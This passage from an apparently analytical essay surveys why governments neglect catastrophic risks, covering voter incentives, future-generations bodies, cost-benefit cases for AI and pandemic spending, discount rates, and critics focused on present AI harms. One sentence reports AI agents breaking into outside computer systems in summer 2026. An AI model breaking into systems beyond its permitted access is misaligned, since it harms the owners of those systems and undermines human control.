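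Wiener later developed the idea into a theory of why people mismanage such risks. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summary of one of his lectures, describes the theory's three main parts. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. The second is "mass numbing", in which concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may move people less than one child in a well. The third is "underdeterrence". The threat of a lawsuit or a lost election normally makes people careful, but it has little force if the disaster would destroy the courts and the voters.

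In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason to act in advance is that people can't learn from such a catastrophe by experiencing it. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since people are uncertain about most things and can often learn by trying. He also expects experts to worry about these risks more than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern with dangers people have experienced.

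Mirror life, which nobody has yet made, fits this description almost perfectly. AI and engineered pathogens fit it less well, because there have been many natural pandemics, and legislators have been able to ask about the AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. Governments therefore have some chance to learn from smaller failures, though perhaps not about the worst cases.

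Wiener is also careful about what follows from his theory. He notes in his 2005 review that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks while ignoring routine ones, which is the opposite of the pattern Posner's account depends on. The number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers less likely ones, so a government can't guard against them all. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that still hit the Earth. The bird flu experiments of 2011 raised the same problem in biology.

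### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters discourage prevention comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters. They also added up federal spending in each county over the three years before each election, both on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods could not distort the result.

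When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, which is roughly what one would expect if politicians were responding to voters.

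Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness. Increasing preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million. It reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage. Including the benefits in later cycles raised this to about $15, assuming a 4 percent annual interest rate and a 6 percent annual loss in the value of assets such as flood defences.

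The $15 figure is an average over past projects, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage, because governments tend to start with the most urgent work. The estimate is also imprecise, with a reported margin of error consistent with anything from about $1.60 to $13 of damage prevented in a single cycle. Even the low figure would justify the spending. But most of the money went on familiar hazards such as floods, so it would be a mistake to apply the $15 figure to AI safety or engineered pandemics, where nobody knows how much damage a dollar of spending prevents.

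The word "myopic" in the title is slightly misleading, because the voters in this study don't seem especially impatient. They did not favour relief more strongly when it came just before an election, and they ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters therefore seem to reward money that they personally receive, which is a problem for preventing any catastrophe, near or distant.

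Attention to prevention also fades quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called hurricane protection their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain most of it.

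Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans supported spending more on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. Many people brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it. They also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

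Voters may be unable to reward prevention spending because they rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few reporters cover work to strengthen a levee. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

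The two findings are compatible, since people can sincerely favour prevention when asked and still vote on other things. An incumbent seeking re-election faces much the same incentive whether voters are uninformed or only want cheques. The difference matters for anyone trying to change that incentive, because publicity might help if voters are uninformed but won't if they only want cheques. In 2006, after Katrina, California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and most of those in Los Angeles supported it although most of the money would go elsewhere. That suggests publicity can work, at least for a while.

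### Politicians who do plan ahead

If elections make politicians short-sighted, the effect should grow as an election approaches. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) tested this with more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada over three years. Each politician had to decide whether to give a crumbling bridge a quick repair that would last 10 years or replace it with a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, with serious traffic disruption in the meantime.

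The researchers found no evidence that politicians closer to an election were more likely to choose the quick repair. Politicians' beliefs about voters mattered far more. Of those asked, 48 percent thought voters focus on the short term and 35 percent thought they focus on the long term. The second group was significantly more willing to build the new bridge. When the researchers described the traffic problems more vividly, support for the new bridge fell, mostly among politicians who thought voters were impatient.

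This is quite strong evidence against the simplest version of the electoral argument, though a bridge is an easy case because everyone can see it and a mayor can cut the ribbon. The link with beliefs could also run the other way, since a politician who likes long-term projects may prefer to think that voters do too.

Two experiments with politicians had mixed results, but neither supports the common view that politicians think only about the next election. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel weighed delayed rewards differently from ordinary citizens. They were also more likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent. An earlier experiment by Sheffer and Loewen found that the closeness of an election affected politicians' patience only slightly.

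Governments have also passed laws whose main benefits were decades away. In 1997 Canada began raising contributions to its public pension plan from about 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent over six years, so that the plan could pay people retiring much later. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and hardly any MPs voted against it. Wiener cites the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol as further cases of countries acting for a shared benefit, contrary to what a strict free-rider theory would predict.

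Even asteroids, which Posner used to illustrate neglect, have since received more attention. In 2005 NASA was spending $4 million of its budget of more than $10 billion on mapping the large ones. In 2022 it changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, to test whether people could deflect one heading for the Earth.

These examples show that democracies can act for the long term, but they are weaker evidence that governments will do so for AI or biotechnology. The Canadian workers who paid more into the pension plan could expect to draw pensions themselves. In 1983, the US Congress voted to raise the retirement age, but only gradually and starting in 2000, and it acted only when the pension fund was about to run out of money. NASA's spacecraft cost a few hundred million dollars, and no industry objected. A binding rule on leading AI companies would impose large costs immediately,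 and no one would see any disaster it prevented.

### Institutions for future generations

Some countries have tried to correct for short-termism by giving an official body the job of thinking about the future. Finland's Committee for the Future is the longest-running parliamentary example. It began as a temporary committee in 1993, during a severe recession that had caught the country unprepared, and became permanent in 2000. It has 17 members of parliament and four clerks, and its main task is to respond to a report on the future that the government issues once per parliamentary term.

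The committee doesn't examine bills or budgets. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), who interviewed members, former chairs and senior officials for *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, explain that this leaves it free to choose its own subjects and makes cooperation between parties easier. It also puts the committee outside most of parliament's work and limits its effect on policy. They argue that the committee might divide along party lines like any other if it took up the most contested questions, but that people might stop noticing it if it avoided them.

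Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature*, measured one of the committee's effects by analysing what members said in the full parliament before, during and after serving on it. In every 300 sentences, members said roughly one more about the future than non-members did. The comparison over time makes it less likely that the committee merely attracted people who already talked about the future. The change is very small, however, and it is in speeches rather than votes.

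The committee covers technology because it is also the Finnish parliament's body for technology assessment. The Finnish Parliament's *Committee for the Future* lists a 2020 report on genetic engineering, which is an official assessment on the uptake scale, and several surveys of radical new technologies. One survey, from 2014, is titled "100 Opportunities for Finland and the world", so at least some of this work is about not missing benefits. The committee can study AI in the same way, but it has no power to make a company or laboratory behave differently.

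Wales has gone further with the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires Welsh public bodies to set long-term objectives and consider how their decisions will affect people in the future. An independent commissioner advises these bodies and can review what they do. They must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but may reject them if they explain why. The commissioner can't block a decision or impose a fine.

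Supporters often credit the Act with stopping a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner opposed the road, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 against the advice of a planning inspector. The first minister cancelled it because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment, so he might well have done so without the Act. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales reported that public bodies had begun to change how they worked but still had to apply the Act much more consistently. Some of those bodies complained that they received their funding too late, and for too short a period, to plan properly.

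The commissioner can influence how a Welsh hospital or council uses AI, but has no authority over the companies that build the models. The British government in London controls exports, defence and most regulation of technology companies, and it has no equivalent law. We can therefore learn from the Welsh example whether a legal duty makes ordinary public bodies look further ahead, but very little about AI or biological catastrophe.

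Stronger bodies have tended not to last. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude from these cases that institutions with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. They recommend starting with weaker measures, such as research institutes, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and statements of how a bill would affect people decades later. Their more ambitious idea is a second chamber of parliament to represent future generations, which they present as a project for the coming decades and centuries.

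Foresight units, which study trends and possible shocks for a government, are easier to create. John and MacAskill report that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has influenced the civil service and made it more receptive to warnings about unlikely catastrophes. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its ministers have had less reason than most to fear losing the next election.

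The US Congress had a comparable body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced about 750 studies, including influential reports on genetics and the biotechnology industry in the 1980s, when regulators were deciding how to treat engineered organisms. Of congressional staff surveyed in 1990, 91 percent found its reports useful or very useful, and by one estimate its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress abolished it to save about $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has since taken over some of this work and published assessments of AI, but Congress is free to ignore them.

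## The view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies acting

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. When the US Department of Transportation considers a new safety rule, its economists estimate how many lives the rule would save, put a dollar value on them and compare the total with the cost. Some economists and philosophers think the same method, applied to pandemics, nuclear war and AI, would justify spending far more than any government does now. If they are right, even officials who care only about keeping today's citizens alive have reason to act.

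Suppose an event would kill 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. A programme that lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would save 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion. The programme would be well worth funding if it cost $330 billion, even though there is a 99.9 percent chance that it would make no difference.

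### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million "value of a statistical life" is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one death on average, not a price on any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Researchers estimate the value by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at their behavior, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

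The method works best for small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death would not pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance, because hardly anyone has $5 million. This is less of a problem for programmes to prevent catastrophes than it sounds, because a realistic one would lower each person's risk by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

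The fullest version of the argument comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far above the thresholds most writers use. Their argument has four premises:

1. The risk is substantial. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant.
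2. Governments know of measures that would help. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and research on making AI systems do what people intend.
3. Paying for all of these for a decade would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
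4. A government should fund measures that pass its own cost-benefit test.

On these figures, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
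| Value of those lives | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost | | $400 billion |

The calculation uses 5/9 because an event that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people gives each person at least that chance of dying. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose conservative values for most of the other numbers. They used the lowest official value of a life and a high discount rate, and counted only American deaths. Americans already alive would gain about 79 percent of the life-years saved, and that share alone is worth about $510 billion. On the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

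The risk estimate is less careful. Ord's 5 percent is the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which might kill fewer than 5 billion people, and Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than some research suggests. But Ord's figures for AI and pandemics cover only disasters from which humanity would never recover, so they leave out a plague that killed 5 billion people but from which humanity later recovered. It is hard to say which error is larger. Spreading the risk evenly over a century is also a strange assumption for AI, because some of the people building it fear a disaster within ten years.

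### Discounting in official appraisal

To find what a future benefit is worth today, an analyst divides it by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until it arrives. Preventing a $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $138 billion today at 2 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent and $1.2 billion at 7 percent, which is less than the cancelled motorway around Newport would have cost.

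The discount rate matters much less over ten years. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit falls to about $1.04 trillion at 2 percent and $646 billion at 7 percent, both of which exceed the cost. Their argument therefore holds at either rate, while the same change in rate would defeat any argument based on benefits to people living in 2126.

That is fortunate for them, because American discount rates have recently fallen and risen again. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on appraising rules. The 2003 version called for using both 3 and 7 percent. According to the National Law Review, a November 2023 revision replaced these with a default of 2 percent, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s. The revision also explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change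 Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. This matters for any disaster that crosses borders.

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text. Two months later the office's director also replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with a version from 1992 (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Much of what Shulman and Thornley propose is programmes rather than rules, so the companion guidance is probably more relevant to their proposals than Circular A-4.

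Britain has moved the other way. The Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, used a discount rate of 3.5 percent for more than twenty years. Half a percentage point was for impatience, and two points reflected the expectation that people will be richer later and so value an extra pound less. The last point was for "catastrophic risk", which combined human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete in unspecified proportions. Oddly, this meant that future benefits counted for less when catastrophe seemed more likely, even if the benefit was protection from catastrophe.

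In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a discount rate of 3 percent. They lowered the growth forecast and subtracted half a percentage point because severe economic disasters, though rare, make saving for the future more valuable. That gave a basic rate of about 2 percent. They then added one percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well.

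Pandemic preparedness does the opposite, since its benefits come when everything else is going badly. Freeman and Groom call projects like this social insurance, and recommended a discount rate of only 1.5 percent for them. The difference is large over long periods, partly because their rates also fall after 30 years. Preventing a £1 trillion loss 100 years from now was worth about £51 billion under the schedule HM Treasury used before the review. It would be worth about £78 billion under the new schedule for ordinary projects, and about £340 billion under the one for social insurance.

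The government adopted the 3 percent headline rate in the November 2026 Budget. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the lower rate was part of a plan to increase investment, so the change is poor evidence that ministers were thinking about catastrophe. The review also advised against using a standard rate for the largest and most complex projects, which could easily include a serious programme against global catastrophe.

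### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk, and that many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of $85,000.

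Nobody can simply buy the risk away, though, so Jones built a model of how much to spend. A society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single future risk of extinction. It should keep shifting money to safety until the last dollar spent there does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, this happens when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

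Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones regards these as cautious values.

Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could in principle remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying values, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent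 in 65 percent of the runs. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. These estimates leave out future generations, and including one more generation the size of the present one raises the main estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

In a third of the simulations, however, the right amount to spend was zero. If the risk in the main case is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the right amount is also zero. This is partly because Jones assumes that the first dollar of safety spending is only slightly more useful than the next. In reality, a few cheap measures may achieve a great deal, and they would be worth paying for even if the risk were small. At the other extreme, it is hard to imagine how anyone could usefully spend 15.8 percent of American GDP, about $4.5 trillion a year, on making AI safe,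 because not enough people know how to do the work. I would trust the general direction of the model's results more than the exact percentages.

The same method can also support taking risks with AI. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI greatly lengthened people's lives, even a fairly large one-time risk of extinction could be worth accepting. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and considers only how much to spend on making it safer, so the paper does not show that governments should slow AI down.

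### How much depends on the probabilities

A critic can accept cost-benefit analysis but reject the probabilities used in it. History provides some evidence about the risk from natural disasters. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in a report by the British government's chief scientific adviser, note that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if nature had more than a one in 500 chance of wiping them out in any century. There is no comparable record for engineered viruses or advanced AI. Beckstead and Ord also warn against taking AI researchers' estimates at face value, because the researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects on society. Ord's later estimates, which Shulman and Thornley use, are also personal judgements.

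Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, only high enough to justify the spending. On their cautious figures, the $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk this decade is 1.85 percent, the package has to remove about a thirtieth of it, which seems achievable. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the package has to remove a third of it, which is much harder. Someone who gives Ord's numbers only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expects almost no danger, should use roughly the lower figure. They could reasonably reject the full package but would still have good reason to fund a cheaper one.

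They also argue that a speculative estimate, if it is unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. But sceptics suspect bias, because most people who publish estimates of doom already worry about it. Surveys of AI researchers in general have also produced estimates of several percent, which weakens this suspicion but does not remove it.

### Weitzman's result on extreme outcomes

Multiplying probabilities by losses can also fail to give a finite answer. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, proved what he called a "dismal theorem". Roughly, if the probability of worse outcomes falls more slowly than their harm grows, the expected loss has no upper limit.

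Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, a 2 percent chance of losing $10 trillion and a 0.4 percent chance of losing $100 trillion. These risks add $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each worse but less likely disaster adds more than the last, and the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops. Weitzman's proof concerns welfare rather than dollars, and it assumes that the harm from losing income grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus replied that these conditions are very special, and that societies do not make unlimited sacrifices to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

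The theorem supports the case for prevention, because an analyst who ignores the worst outcomes may be leaving out most of the problem. But it also undermines the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can say how much prevention is worth. Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by counting a limited number of American lives at a fixed dollar value. At $7 million each, even the deaths of all Americans would be valued at about $2,300 trillion, which is enormous but finite. The total would be much harder to bound if it included everyone who might ever live.

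### Whether the spending would work

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least supported number in the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours but differ in whatever we are unsure about. They claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This is plausible, but they don't have the kind of evidence that Healy and Malhotra had for disaster preparedness.

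Ord was sympathetic to the conclusion but objected that a government should judge each part of the package separately. The whole package returns about $1.60 per dollar on the cautious figures, so the weaker parts may well cost more than they are worth. The parts also overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's own example, safer laboratory research and an early-warning network would each, alone, cut the risk from engineered pathogens from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Whichever comes second only cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, which is half the reduction for the same money.

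The cost-benefit case is also weaker for smaller countries. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and puts a much lower official value on a life, perhaps a fifth of America's. The same package would therefore bring Britain roughly a twenty-fifth of the benefit and fail the test badly.

Shulman and Thornley answer that their main calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and that each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test on more favorable assumptions. They add that countries for which the package is too expensive could share the cost. Ord responds that international agreements are hard to reach even when everyone would gain, and that an argument that depends on them is less ordinary than it first appeared.

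The objections weaken the $400 billion total much more than the case for cheap measures. By the same arithmetic, a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by about one in 650,000. Many measures could meet that standard, but no one could check whether they had, and an official could use the same calculation to defend almost any programme described as preventing catastrophe.

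### What longtermism would add

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. The best-known argument for it is that the future could contain an enormous number of people with good lives, so human extinction would be an overwhelming loss. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, lowering its chance by one in a million, a change too small for anyone to notice, would save a million lives on average. At $10 million each, without discounting, those lives would be worth $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year.

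Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies policies too extreme for a democracy. A government that followed it might pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it.

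They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. Work on AI safety and pandemics is a high priority under both approaches, and once a government had paid for the best measures, further spending would reduce the risk much less. The main exception is refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify these because they would save hardly anyone alive today. But people will pay for things that don't benefit them, such as protecting wilderness they will never visit, and some economists and lawyers want government cost-benefit analyses to count this. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it.

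Ord disagreed with much of this. He argued that voters elect representatives partly to exercise moral judgement, and that people admire leaders who saw an injustice before the public did, as with slavery. He also thought the extreme policy was a straw man, because a person can believe that future people matter equally and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of those alive now. Shulman and Thornley replied that they had no objection to arguing on behalf of future generations, only to imposing costs far beyond what the present generation would willingly pay. They said that more moderate forms of longtermism avoid this but don't specify how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to deserve treasury funding.

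That is an advantage of cost-benefit analysis, although its precision is partly false when the probabilities are guesses. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to using it in politics, so that other citizens needn't fear what they would do with power. It is unclear how anyone could enforce such a promise.

Ord also had a practical worry, that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants who have to apply a spending test but bores most voters and politicians and repels some of them. Shulman and Thornley accept that advocates can use whatever arguments persuade people, as long as the policies would pass a cost-benefit test. But officials can appraise a policy only after someone has proposed it. Circular A-4 and the Green Book explain how to value a proposed measure, but neither requires a government to look for catastrophes it has overlooked.

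## The view that present harms and resilience should come first

Many critics think officials already hear too much about catastrophe, whereas the cost-benefit case for prevention assumes that governments overlook it. Some of these critics want governments to attend to the people AI is hurting now, while others worry more that frightened legislators could harm a useful technology. Still others expect AI to transform society but think institutions such as courts and hospitals will largely determine how fast, so they want to prepare those institutions.

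### Accountability for the harm AI does now

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later took a similar position, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* makes a fuller version of the argument. It is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI carries long-term risks but objects to the longtermist calculation, in which even a small chance of losing countless future lives outweighs any wrong done to people today. Under that calculation, neither the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams nor a million arrests like it could ever come first. AlgorithmWatch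 thinks work on present harms and work on future risks could in principle help each other, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks its own concerns higher.

The method may also miss dangers that are hard to model. Human rights violations can weaken a democracy, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate against a real threat to humanity. AlgorithmWatch considers this path to collapse about as plausible as one that starts with misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. It admits that empirical research would be needed to show that longtermists are biased against such paths.

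AI companies may also benefit from talk of extinction. Their profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and at that point profits would no longer matter. A rule on discrimination or a data centre's water use could cost them money this year. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the chief executives' warnings a "misdirection play" and complains that the executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

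Later events have weakened this part of the argument. After the September 2026 warnings, legislators proposed to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would hurt the companies far more than a rule on water use. A cynical executive might have expected no such bill to pass, but relying on that would have been an odd risk to take. Barrett also describes a meeting that month where New Jersey residents questioned their congresswoman about both data centres and machines that improve themselves, so fear of the machines had not made them forget the data centres.

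AlgorithmWatch offers only weak evidence that longtermists have influenced Congress. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. That doesn't show that Katz had anything to do with Heinrich's role, and the forums also heard from people who thought the fears were exaggerated.

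AlgorithmWatch would rather governments and researchers assess how particular AI systems affect people's rights, and include those people in the assessment. It examined chatbots' answers to voters before elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that the safeguards against misinformation did not reliably protect regional candidates. It also investigates the spread of data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

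### Survey experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

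One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. This is how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group:

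| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | –0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, both increases in the first row remained significant, as did the 0.18 increase in the second. So the headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm.

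The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. There is no particular reason to think the headlines distracted British readers but not Americans, though the third experiment can't rule this out because it had no British participants. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

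This is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public indifferent to bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do.

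Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, which quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. That may be right about public opinion. But AlgorithmWatch also complains about money, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, and a survey of newspaper readers cannot show where that money would otherwise have gone. A foundation worried about extinction might have spent it on pandemics rather than algorithmic discrimination.

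Congress also provides a little evidence that alarm about extinction did not end legislators' interest in present harms. When that alarm was at its height, the AI measure with the best chance of passing dealt with household electricity bills, though Congress passed little about either concern.

### The cost of rules written out of fear

Writing for R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, Thierer (2023) defends "permissionless innovation" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He means a general freedom to develop new technology unless there is a good reason to stop it. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

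Precaution can prevent useful inventions, such as new medicines, and this harm is easy to miss because people don't know what they have lost. People also learn to make a technology safer by using it. Thierer cites historical work arguing that regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Nuclear power is a strong example because countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents.

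He has two further objections to global controls on AI. Many countries would refuse to give up a capability that their adversaries were developing, so a ban would be futile. Enforcing one might also require mass surveillance or bring countries into conflict, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He prefers constant communication between governments and "soft law", meaning informal standards and professional norms. R Street Institute has not softened its position since, and in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) it describes the bill's measures as some of the most radical in American legislative history.

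In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, given at one of the Senate forums in 2023, Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar thought it would have been a mistake to halt physics for that reason. The accelerator started in 2008, helped to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, and caused no such disaster.

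The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the accelerator's collisions, without destroying it. Nobody can make a similar argument about machines more capable than people, because no such machines have existed.

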